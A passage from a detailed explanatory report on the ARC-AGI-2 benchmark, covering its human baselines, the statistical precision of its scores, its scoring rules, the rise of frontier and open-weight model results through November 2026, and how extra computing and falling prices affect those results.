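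An academic panel also reviews the testing methods, data security and publication standards, but it doesn't check every result. It began with four members: Todd Gureckis, a psychologist at New York University; Guy Van den Broeck, a computer scientist at UCLA; Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute; and Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia. The Foundation expected to add more, but its policy now lists only three members, and Van den Broeck isn't one of them.

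Outright falsification seems unlikely, because anyone can rerun a model on the public tasks with the Foundation's own program and notice if its hidden-task score is far too high by comparison. A small distortion would be harder to detect, because nobody outside the Foundation can rerun the hidden tasks. The Fable 5 refusal is also some evidence that the Foundation will accept a gap in its leaderboard to protect its test.

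Favouritism could more easily enter through routine choices about which models, effort levels and settings to test. In June 2026 the Foundation noticed that OpenAI's and Google's models, unlike other companies' models, were replying to its ARC-AGI-3 prompt with a move but no visible reasoning. It changed the prompt but didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost an estimated $40,000. Nothing suggests that sponsorship played a part, but the prompt's wording had affected companies' models differently, and the Foundation alone decided how to fix it. After a later dispute with OpenAI over settings on the same benchmark, Chollet accepted that companies could use different general-purpose settings if the settings and cost were clearly reported, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

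If a company or developer manipulates a result, the Foundation can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the offender from future tests. The board decides after hearing from the panel. The policy provides only a feedback email address for complaints against the Foundation itself.

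## What does a percentage on the test mean?

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, it listed human scores of 100% for a "human panel" and 60% for the panel's average beside the models' scores. The technical paper later added 75% and 66%. All four figures come from the ARC Prize Foundation's trials with volunteers, so whether a model that scores 70% has beaten people depends on which figure the reader picks.

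### The human study

The Foundation tested members of the public in San Diego between November 2024 and May 2025. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper reports 407 participants and 515 sessions of 90 minutes. Up to 34 people at a time sat in a conference room, each working alone at a computer on tasks in random order. Participants earned $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

The volunteers came from many occupations. None of the traits they reported, including programming experience and skill at maths or puzzles, clearly predicted how well they did. This fits the claim that the tasks need no special training, though self-ratings are a crude way to check.

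The human testers made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test outputs and got 8,277 right, or 62%. Many of those outputs belonged to tasks that the ARC Prize Foundation later dropped, so 62% isn't a score on the finished benchmark.

The human score also reflects time pressure. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each task they solved, so they did better to skip a hard task than to spend twenty minutes on it, whereas a model gains nothing by skipping. The paper counts viewing a task for more than five seconds as an attempt, even if the person then skipped it. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes.

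### Why the human averages differ

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of evaluation tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate on each task, averaged over the tasks |
| 66% | Share of all attempts at the final test outputs that succeeded |
| 62% | The same share, with the dropped tasks included |
| 60% | Average in the launch table, which doesn't explain the calculation |

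The human panel's 100% score follows from how tasks were selected. A candidate task passed screening only if at least two people solved it within two attempts, and those two people could differ from task to task. If ten people tried every task and only two solved each one, the panel would score 100% and its average member 20%. For a task with several test outputs, screening required only one correct output from each of the two people, although the paper also reports that two outside testers completed every task in the evaluation sets.

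Few people tried each puzzle. The Foundation's summary of *ARC-AGI-2* gives an average of nine or ten, but the paper's totals work out at about seven attempts per test output. With so few attempts, a very hard task can enter the benchmark by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task and seven people try it, there is about a 15% chance that two or more succeed, and the task then enters with a recorded success rate of at least 29%. Some puzzles are therefore probably harder for people than the records suggest, and a fresh group of volunteers would probably score slightly lower.

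The gap between 75% and 66% comes from weighting. Suppose two people try an easy task and both solve it, while ten try a hard one and four solve it. The average success rate across the two tasks is 70%, but only six of the twelve attempts, or 50%, succeeded. The May 2025 version of *ARC-AGI-2* had described the 66% differently, as the share of attempted tasks that the average test-taker solved, and that figure can differ from the share of all attempts that succeeded.

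The 60% figure is the hardest to trace. According to notes under the launch table, it applies to the Semi-Private set, but ARC Prize's dataset page lists 66% for the Public Evaluation set. The Foundation balanced those sets to within a point, so the difference must come from the data or how it was counted. The launch also came two months before the study ended. The 60% figure is still on Epoch AI's page about *ARC-AGI-2*.

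Like a model's score, the 75% is an average over tasks, but it seems to cover the whole benchmark, including training tasks that most people found easy. The 66% is a better comparison because the dataset page gives it for evaluation tasks, with 60% as a lower estimate. By that standard, a model that scores 80% does better than the average volunteer did under the study's conditions.

A model with a high score may still do worse than a capable person with plenty of time. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, but the paper reports no such individual result for ARC-AGI-2. A fair machine score to compare with the panel's 100% would be the share of tasks that at least two of several models solved.

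People's results on ARC-AGI-1 show a similar gap between individuals and groups. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of online crowd-workers, estimated average accuracy at 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks and 76.2% on the training tasks. But for 790 of the 800 tasks, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. People's average scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are similar, but they allow only a loose comparison of the benchmarks' difficulty because the studies recruited participants differently and tested them under different conditions.

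### What a human answer costs

The launch table listed the human cost as $17 per task. ARC Prize based this figure on what it had spent, but estimated the true cost of a person's work at $2 to $5. It had set the pay to encourage people to attend, but only 70% of those who registered came.

The paper's totals allow a rough check of the human cost. In an average session, a volunteer made 26 attempts, produced 16 correct outputs, and would have earned about $195 to $230, more than half of which was the fee for attending. That is $12 to $14 per correct output, or $7.50 to $9 per attempt. The cost per attempt is closer to a model's cost per task, because both average over failures.

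A model that costs $10 per task is cheaper than people by the official figure but more expensive by the Foundation's own estimate of what people's work is worth. The claim that a model is cheaper than a person is much safer once the model costs less than $2 per task.

### What the 85% threshold stands for

The 85% target dates from the 2024 competition. A day after that contest opened, ARC Prize (2024) called it "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered 95% to 100%. They chose 85% partly because of earlier research and partly because it seemed high enough to call the benchmark solved while allowing for some flawed tasks.

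The original announcement had also given 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation set. Knoop corrected that mistake in the same post. Researchers had by then tested people only on the easier training tasks.

ARC Prize later carried the 85% figure over to ARC-AGI-2, a harder test with its own human data. On that test, 85% means solving 102 of 120 tasks. This is well above the average volunteer's score and below the panel's 100%, and it matches no measured human score. In the 2024 post, the organisers called beating the benchmark necessary but not sufficient for AGI.

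The prize also requires 85% on the Private set under the competition's offline rules, so a commercial model that scores 85% on the leaderboard hasn't met the condition. In its 2025 rules, ARC Prize asked for a cost of roughly $2.50 per task. The hardware limit was tighter in practice, because $50 of computing for 240 tasks is about 21 cents per task.

Reaching the threshold unlocked a Grand Prize of $700,000 in 2025. In 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, it unlocks only a Bonus Prize of $150,000, and judges now award the Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution.

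### How precise is a score?

A score on 120 tasks is an estimate of how a system would do on all puzzles of the same kind. If *p* is the share solved and *n* the number of tasks, its standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 120) ≈ 0.033

for a score of 85%. In other words, if the Foundation wrote many equally hard sets of 120 tasks, the system's scores would typically land about 3.3 points from its long-run average. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide in each direction, or 6.4 points, and runs from about 79% to 91%. This treats the tasks as independent draws from a large pool, which is a simplification.

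Whether a system passes a fixed threshold therefore depends partly on chance. A system that would solve 80% of such puzzles in the long run has about a one in ten chance of reaching 85% on a particular set.

Two models that score 85.0% and 83.3% differ by only two tasks, 102 against 100. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 120 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 4.7 points, nearly three times the 1.7-point gap.

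However, both models face the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, and a puzzle that both models solve, or both fail, doesn't show which is better. Suppose both solve 97 tasks and both fail 15. Of the remaining eight, the first model alone solves five and the second alone solves three. The standard error of the difference is then about 2.4 points, half as large as before.

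That still isn't enough to show that one model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the eight disagreements would be like a coin toss, and eight tosses split five to three or more unevenly 73% of the time. A lead must be at least six tasks, or 5 percentage points, to pass the conventional 5% significance test, and a six-task lead passes only if the trailing model solves no task that the leader missed.

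By that standard, the best current scores are too close to rank the models. In ARC Prize's results for November 2026, GPT-6.2 has 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 93.8% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 92.5%, a difference of four tasks between the highest and lowest.

Outsiders can compare two systems task by task only on the public tasks, for which Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI* collects the results of 80 systems across both grid benchmarks. On the hidden tasks, they can't tell whether a system with a two-task lead got different results from its rival on two tasks or on twenty.

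By the same arithmetic, an honest outside submission would often fail ARC Prize's 3-point check by chance. The public and semi-private scores come from separate sets of tasks, so for a system that solves 85% of such puzzles, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the system would fail about half the time. A system that solves 95% would still fail about three times in ten.

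A model's score can also vary between runs on the same tasks, and a single run doesn't show by how much. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may solve a puzzle on one run and miss it on the next. A model that always solved 90 of 120 tasks, never solved six and had an even chance on each of the other 24 would average 85%, but its score on any one run would typically differ from that by about 2 points.

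The 3.3-point standard error already includes this kind of luck. But we can't tell from one run how much of the error comes from the model and how much from the choice of tasks. Averaging several runs would reduce only the part that comes from the model.

### Part credit

Claude Opus 4.8's score of 72.08% equals 86.5 of 120 tasks, so it appears to include half credit for a task. Other scores also convert to fractions of a task. ARC Prize lists 90.4% for Claude Opus 5, which is 108.5 tasks, and 93.8% for Fable 5.2, which is 112.5. Opus 4.8's score at low effort, 62.22%, is 74 and two-thirds.

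The halves and thirds fit a rule in which each task is worth one point, split equally among its test outputs, so two right out of three earn two-thirds of a point. If the score were instead the share of all test outputs that a model got right, no plausible number of outputs would produce all of Opus 4.8's scores. A grid with even one wrong cell still earns nothing.

The written rules don't settle how test outputs count toward the score. The dataset page says that a test-taker solves a task only by getting every test output right. The competition page says that the final score is an average "across all task test outputs", which would give a task with two outputs twice the weight of a task with one. ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), the guide to the program that scores commercial models, sets the number of attempts for each output but doesn't explain how outputs combine into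 a task score. The sharing rule is therefore inferred from the published numbers, though the evidence for it is fairly strong.

The choice can matter near a threshold. Suppose 80 tasks have one test output and 40 have two. A system solves 72 of the single-output tasks. Of the two-output tasks, it gets both outputs right on 28, one right on six and neither right on six.

| Scoring rule | Result | Score |
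|---|---|---|
| Every output in a task must be right | 100 of 120 tasks | 83.3% |
| All test outputs count equally | 134 of 160 outputs | 83.8% |
| Each task's point is shared among its outputs | 103 of 120 points | 85.8% |

The same answers score above 85% with part credit and below 85% when only whole tasks count. The volunteers' 66% average in the paper counts individual test outputs, and their average on whole tasks would be somewhat lower. A model's part-credit score is therefore more comparable to the 66% than its strict score is.

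## How did frontier models go from under 5% to above 90%?

Frontier models, the most capable commercial models of their day, made most of this gain in about four months. The best verified score on the Semi-Private set rose from 18.3% in October 2025, or 22 of the 120 tasks, to 84.6% in February 2026, or between 101 and 102 tasks. Scores rose more slowly before that because models could solve almost none of the tasks, and more slowly afterwards because few tasks were left to solve.

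These are results for single models, with no outside software to check or improve their answers.

### The record

The table lists the main results on the Semi-Private set, with the effort setting or reasoning budget for some models. Scores from 9 June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's running list, which doesn't include costs. A dash means no cost is given.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task | Verified? |
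|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | o3 (medium) | 2.9% | $2.52 | Yes |
| Jul 2025 | Grok 4 | About 16% | — | Yes |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | About 10% | — | Yes |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 18.3% | — | Yes |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | Yes |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | — | Unofficial |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (64,000 tokens) | 37.6% | $2.20 | Yes |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | — | Yes |
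| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 69% | — | Yes |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | — | Yes |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | — | Yes |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | — | Yes |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | — | Unclear |
| 1 Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (high) | 72.1% | $2.74 | Yes |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | — | Yes |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | — | Yes |
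| 24 Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 90.4% | — | Yes |
| 2 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | — | Yes |
| 22 Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | — | Yes |
| 29 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.2% | — | Yes |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | — | Yes |
| 10 Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | — | Yes |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | — | Yes |

ARC Prize's list gives a single score of 95.0% for GPT-6's Astra, Sol and Luna versions, and a single score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2's Astra and Sol versions. The list doesn't show which version earned each score, though news reports tend to credit Astra.

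Sites that collect scores from many places are a poor substitute for the Foundation's list. The tracking site AI Stats, on a page also called *ARC-AGI-2*, lists GPT-5 Pro at 73.3%, four times its verified score. The site notes that it inferred this number from GPT-5.4. It also gives GPT-4.5 a score of 80%, compared with the Foundation's result of 0.0%, and a date of 27 February 2025, almost a month before the benchmark existed.

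It is unclear whether the Foundation verified GPT-5.5's score of 85.0%. The directory There's An AI For That labels the score as self-reported on its page *ARC-AGI-2*. That label may only mean that the directory copied the number from OpenAI's announcement, and companies often quote scores that the Foundation has verified.

### From 3% to 54% in 2025

On 5 June 2025, after testing the major reasoning models, ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-2 "remains completely unsolved". The first large improvement came a month later, when Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, solved about 19 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed in August but solved only about 12. GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version that uses more computing for each answer, narrowly passed Grok 4 in October.

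Scores began rising faster in November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% and, within days, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6%. OpenAI improved even more, from 17.6% with GPT-5.1 to 52.9% with the standard version of GPT-5.2, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, which cites OpenAI's own figures. That is a gain of about 42 tasks between models released about a month apart. GPT-5.2 Pro scored only slightly higher, at 54.2%.

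The top score at the end of November depends on whether previews count. Google let the Foundation test an early version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that spends much longer on each problem, and it scored 45.1%. But in its 5 December review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) named Opus 4.5 the top verified commercial model, at 37.6%. Previews are unofficial on ARC Prize's leaderboard, and the Foundation planned to retest Deep Think after its release.

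### From 54% to 96% in 2026

Three models achieved strong scores in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69%, only three or four tasks above the 66% average of the Foundation's volunteers. The new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think then scored 84.6%, solving about 47 more tasks than the November preview of the same name. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on 19 February, scored 77.1%.

Deep Think had missed the 85% mark by half a task. GPT-5.4 Pro missed it by two tasks in March, and GPT-5.5 reached it exactly in April.

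GPT-5.6 is the first entry above 90% on ARC Prize's list, with 92.5% on 9 July. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% and is listed under an earlier date, the day the model launched. Claude Opus 5 passed 90% later in July, and GPT-6 raised the record to 95.0% at the start of September. GPT-6.2 holds the current record of 95.8%, set on 17 November.

Cheaper models' scores also rose quickly. Google's Flash models, which are faster and less expensive than its other models, scored 60.4% on 21 July, 84.6% on 13 August and 89.2% on 2 September. The August model matched Deep Think's February score within six months.

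But only three of the 14 developers on the list, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have passed 85%. The best results from the other 11 range from 1.9% to 81.7%. The lowest is from Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which was tested in October 2026 and scored the same as o3 at low effort eighteen months earlier. xAI, which led in July 2025, has also fallen behind. Its Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% in September 2026, below the 67.1% that Grok 4.6 scored a month before.

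### What have the makers said about the jumps?

The companies have given few details about why their scores rose. OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for good answers) and alignment (getting the model to do what its users intend). These cover most of the work of building a model, so the statement does little to explain any particular gain.

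xAI was more specific about Grok 4. It said that it had trained the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors, at a scale that companies had previously used for pretraining. If this is what raised the score, then extra training in reasoning did what years of growth in pretrained models had not. But xAI had also collected much more training data, and it didn't publish a comparison that would separate the two effects.

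Google describes Deep Think as a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. In November it scored 14 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. On one puzzle that ARC Prize examined, Deep Think used 138,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 96 for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Foundation thinks that longer reasoning helps because it lets a model try ideas and check them. For example, it quotes Opus 4.5 writing that an answer "might not fully satisfy the puzzle's constraints" before reconsidering it. But longer reasoning doesn't help on every puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro solved the one above with about 1/1,400 as much text, and the Foundation acknowledges that models at high effort write more even when they don't need to.

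Most of the rise from one generation to the next probably came from changes to the models themselves rather than from longer reasoning. Three models in the table cost roughly the same per task. o3 scored 2.9% for $2.52 in April 2025, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for $2.20 in November, and Opus 4.8 scored 72.1% for $2.74 in June 2026. A dollar probably bought more computing in 2026, but the number of puzzles solved rose from three or four to about 86 on a similar budget.

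ARC Prize's review of 2025 suggests a more general explanation, which is that reasoning models can reliably automate a kind of task if the underlying model knows enough about the subject and answers can be checked. Grid puzzles clearly meet the second condition, because a solver can test a proposed rule on the examples. The first condition is harder to reconcile with a benchmark that is supposed to need no special knowledge, but the Foundation suspected that the models had become familiar with ARC puzzles in particular.

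The Foundation concluded that such tasks needed "no new science", and that the remaining gap in accuracy on its grid puzzles was mainly an engineering problem. At the launch in March 2025, it had expected progress to require new algorithms or systems. The new forecast held up well, at least for commercial models, since Deep Think came within half a task of 85% about ten weeks later. The Foundation still thought reaching high accuracy efficiently would take new ideas.

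Nobody has publicly explained the biggest jumps in detail. OpenAI gained 35 points between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Anthropic gained about 31 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Google gained 39 between the two versions of Deep Think. ARC Prize's *Blog* has no post between the December review and the launch of ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026, a period that included some of the fastest months.

To find the cause, a company could run an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient at a time. It might train two otherwise identical models, one with the latest reinforcement learning and one without, and publish both ARC-AGI-2 scores. It could do the same for any grid puzzles in the training data. No company seems to have published such a test for the models in the table, probably in part because training methods are commercial secrets.

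The timing of releases is weak evidence that some gains came from later stages of training rather than from pretraining a new model. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% in September 2026, and an updated version scored 78.1% five weeks later. Google's Flash models gained 24 points in just over three weeks. Pretraining a large model from scratch usually takes months. But companies develop several models at once and choose when to release them, so two models released three weeks apart may have been in development for very different lengths of time.

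### How far behind are open-weight models?

A model has open weights if anyone can download the numbers inside its neural network and run it on their own computers. The Foundation tested several such models in July 2026, when the overall record was already 92.5%.

Inkling, from the San Francisco company Thinking Machines, scored 36.5% on 15 July, 56 points below the record. Opus 4.5 had passed that score almost eight months earlier, the previous November. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gives Inkling's size as 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion at a time.

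DeepSeek did much better two weeks later. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, that model scored 61.4% at maximum effort for $0.04 per task. It was 31 points below the record but slightly less than six months behind the frontier, since Opus 4.6 had reached about 69% on 5 February. Opus 4.8 at low effort had scored almost the same, 62.2%, at about forty times the cost per task.

Size doesn't explain the differences among these models. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports that Inkling Small, released two weeks after Inkling, has less than a third of the parameters and scores one point lower on the firm's index of general ability. On ARC-AGI-2, Inkling Small scored higher than Inkling, with 40.1%. DeepSeek's Flash and Pro models were within half a task of each other when ARC Prize scored them in July and August. These margins are too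 small to show that either smaller model is better, but a large advantage for the larger models would have been visible.

The gap had narrowed to 13 points by 5 November, when Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and the record was GPT-6's 95.0%. If Inkling 2 Small's weights are open, as those of both earlier Inkling models were, its score is the best open-weight result on the list.

Measured in months, however, the gap had not narrowed. Deep Think had passed 81.7% almost nine months earlier. Leaving out Deep Think and the Pro models, which use unusually large amounts of computing, GPT-5.5 had passed it about six and a half months earlier. In July, the best open-weight model was less than six months behind by either comparison. The gap in points shrank because the leading models had little room left to improve, while open-weight models were still gaining quickly.

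These estimates are fairly rough because they depend on which models the Foundation tested and when. An open-weight model that it never tested, or tested before the list begins in June, could have reached one of these scores sooner, so the true delay may be shorter.

### Why are gains near the top harder to read?

The record score has followed an S-shaped curve. It rose about 15 points between April and October 2025, 66 points in the next four months, and only 11 points in the following nine months. Scores on any fixed test that models do well on will flatten somewhat near the top, because no score can exceed 100%.

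One way to correct for the ceiling is to compare odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks. A rise from 50% to 67% doubles the odds, and a rise from 90% to 95% roughly doubles them too. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 65 tasks and failed 55, for odds of 1.2 to 1. The odds were 5.5 to 1 for Deep Think in February and 23 to 1 for GPT-6.2 in November. They grew more than fourfold in the two months before Deep Think's result, but took nine months to grow fourfold again.

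By this measure progress did slow, but including Deep Think exaggerates the slowdown. Without Deep Think and the Pro models, the odds grew fivefold in the four and a half months from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, then fourfold in the seven months to GPT-6.2. The remaining slowdown may also reflect the test more than the models, if the last few puzzles are much harder than the rest.

The test has become too small to measure further progress well because so few failures are left. GPT-6.2 failed the equivalent of five of the 120 tasks. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works better than the simple margin-of-error formula this close to 100%, gives a range of about 91% to 98% for the model's long-run score. The model might therefore fail one such puzzle in eleven or one in fifty, a difference that would matter a lot to a buyer who needed reliable answers.

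The percentages now provide little information, as OpenAI's autumn models show. GPT-6, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 scored the equivalent of 114, 113 and 115 tasks over eleven weeks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* called Astra a "noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", largely because of its results on ARC-AGI-3's interactive games, but on ARC-AGI-2 the whole GPT-6 family improved on GPT-5.6 by three tasks.

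The highest possible score may also be below 100%. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score exactly 98.5%, and no model on the list scores higher. Ten models are unlikely to stop at the same figure by chance, so they probably fail the same one or two puzzles, which might be flawed, ambiguous or unusually hard. ARC-AGI-2 could contain such puzzles too. If two of its 120 tasks had faulty answers, a perfect solver would score 98.3%, and GPT-6.2 would be three tasks below the maximum instead of five.

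So far, though, chance seems to account for many of the top-scoring models' failures. ARC Prize's page for Claude Opus 5 shows which public tasks it solved in two runs, one at high effort and one at max. It failed 14 of the 120 tasks at least once but only three of them both times. At max effort, it solved eight tasks that it had failed at high effort, and failed three that it had solved. Counting a task as solved if either run succeeded would raise the score to 117 of 120, or 97.5%. A later model could therefore gain several points by being more consistent, without solving any kind of puzzle that Opus 5 can't.

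## How much does more computing per puzzle help?

Extra computing helps a capable model a lot at first and very little after that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 33.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort and 85.0% at extra-high effort, while its cost per task rose from $0.35 to $1.87. Weaker models gained almost nothing. OpenAI's o3, released a year earlier, stayed below 7% at every setting.

### Where do the effort curves flatten?

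The Foundation's leaderboard connects a model's results at different effort levels into a curve, which has four points for GPT-5.5. ARC Prize notes that these curves typically level off as thinking time increases.

| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Points gained per doubling of cost | Cost of each extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.0% | $0.35 | — | — |
| Medium | 70.4% | $0.86 | 29 | $1.36 |
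| High | 83.3% | $1.45 | 17 | $4.57 |
| Extra high | 85.0% | $1.87 | 5 | $25 |

Points per doubling is the rise in score divided by log₂ of the cost ratio. From low to medium effort, the cost rose 2.46 times, or 1.3 doublings, and the score rose 37.4 points, or about 29 points per doubling. The last column divides the extra cost of running all 120 tasks by the number of extra tasks solved. By the final step, each extra task solved cost about $25, more than the $17 per task that the Foundation listed for its human testers.

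The odds of solving a task also grew more slowly with each step, so the 100% ceiling doesn't explain all of this. Each doubling of cost multiplied GPT-5.5's odds by 3.4 on the first step, 2.7 on the second and 1.4 on the last. But the last step was a difference of only two tasks, so much of the drop to 1.4 could be luck.

Claude Opus 4.8 levelled off at a lower score than GPT-5.5. Medium effort cost 42% more than low effort and raised the score from 62.22% to 71.67%. High effort cost 15% more than medium and raised the score to 72.08%, a gain of half a task. Even at low effort, Opus 4.8 cost more per task than GPT-5.5 did at high effort, so Anthropic's settings may cover only the later part of the curve of score against cost. Faulty or impossible puzzles can't explain why Opus 4.8 levelled off at about 72%, because GPT-5.5 reached about 85%.

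DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 46.0% at low effort, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at max. Going from high to max added about half as many points as going from low to high. ARC Prize gives a cost only for max effort, so the gain per doubling of cost is unknown.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's results on individual public tasks help explain the flattening. Extra effort made no difference on task 1ae2feb7, which the model solved at all three settings, or on task 13e47133, which it failed at all three. It helped on tasks such as 195c6913, which the model solved only at max. As effort increases, fewer such tasks are left to solve. Chance also affects the results, since the model solved task 0934a4d8 at high effort but failed it at both low and max.

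ARC Prize had seen similar waste in o3 in April 2025. At high effort, o3 used more tokens than at medium effort to reach the same answers. Its wrong answers also tended to be longer than its right ones, but this doesn't mean that longer reasoning makes a model less accurate, because models take longer on hard puzzles and also fail them more often. Measuring the effect of extra computing requires running the same tasks at different settings.

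The best effort setting for a customer depends on how much a wrong answer matters. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. GPT-5.5's cost-of-pass is $1.06 at low effort and $2.20 at extra high, so low effort is the cheapest way to collect correct answers from a large supply of puzzles. But low effort is a poor choice for someone who needs one particular puzzle solved, because a model that has failed a hard puzzle at low effort will probably fail it again. Cost-of-pass doesn't reflect this, since it is calculated as if each retry had the same chance of success as the first attempt.

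### Which models did extra computing fail to help?

In 2025, for example, more computing helped OpenAI's o4-mini only slightly. It scored 1.6% at low effort, for $0.05 per task, and 2.3% at medium effort, for $0.23 per task, a gain of less than one task for more than four times the cost.

The high-effort runs of o3 and o4-mini were too incomplete to publish that April. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* (2025) later listed scores for these runs of 6.5% for o3 and 6.1% for o4-mini. Each score amounts to seven or eight tasks, barely above the level the designers regarded as noise. The more expensive o3-pro scored 4.9% for $7.55 per task.

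The same article warned that companies can "buy" accuracy with extra computing, and argued that "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." The warning applied to ARC-AGI-1, where o3 scored 41% at low effort and 60.8% at high effort. On ARC-AGI-2, accuracy stayed very low however much computing was used.

GPT-5.5 at its lowest setting scored almost seven times as high as o3-pro for less than a twentieth of the cost. METR distinguishes between new models that reach the same scores as old ones for less money and new models that reach scores the old ones could hardly have reached at any cost. It quotes a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues that found gains between generations of models came mainly from greater reach and reliability. The o3 results fit that pattern, because if GPT-5.5 were merely a cheaper o3, spending more than twenty times as much on o3-pro should have produced a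 similar score, near 33%.

The kind of extra computing may matter as well as the amount. On ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview's high-compute run gained 1.6 points per doubling of computing, mostly by generating more answers to each puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 gained an average of 21 points per doubling when OpenAI's effort setting made it reason for longer. The comparison is loose because the preview started from 75.7% on an easier benchmark. But longer reasoning may help more because the model can build on what it has already tried, whereas generating many separate answers repeats much of the same work.

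### How fast has the price of a score fallen?

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task in December 2025. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% at $0.04 per task. The price had fallen about 390-fold in less than eight months, for a slightly higher score. Because the $0.04 is rounded to the nearest cent, the ratio could be from about 350 to 450.

Other pairs of models give very different rates.

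| Earlier result | Later result | Times cheaper | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro: 31% for $0.81 | GPT-5.5 (low): 33.0% for $0.35 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6% for $2.20 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (max): 61.4% for $0.04 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro: 54.2% for $15.72 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (max): 61.4% for $0.04 | 390 | Under 8 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think: 84.6% for $13.62 | GPT-5.5 (extra high): 85.0% for $1.87 | 7 | 2 |

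In the first row, the cost falls about sevenfold per year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year. At that rate, prices would have fallen only three- or fourfold between GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The 390-fold figure is so large partly because the comparison starts with GPT-5.2 Pro. Pro models cost much more to run for small gains, and the standard GPT-5.2 scored only 1.3 points lower, so much of the $15.72 probably added very little to the score. The comparison also ends with an unusually cheap model. Even so, the 55-fold fall in cost from Opus 4.5, which wasn't a Pro model, is far faster than Epoch AI's trend.

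Epoch AI gives several reasons for falling costs. Better training lets smaller models match older, larger ones, sometimes by imitating a stronger model's reasoning (distillation). Companies also run models more efficiently on better chips, and some models need fewer tokens to reach an answer. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

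Epoch AI also warns that the trend may be partly an artefact of benchmarks, because distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other work. A 390-fold fall in the price of solving grid puzzles is therefore weak evidence about the price of other tasks.

### What does the retail cost leave out?

The leaderboard doesn't show how much of a model's cost per task comes from the number of tokens and how much from their price. DeepSeek charges $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*). If nearly all of the $0.04 per task went on output, the model wrote around 145,000 tokens per puzzle across all its attempts. At Claude Fable 5.1's base price of $50 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost over $7.

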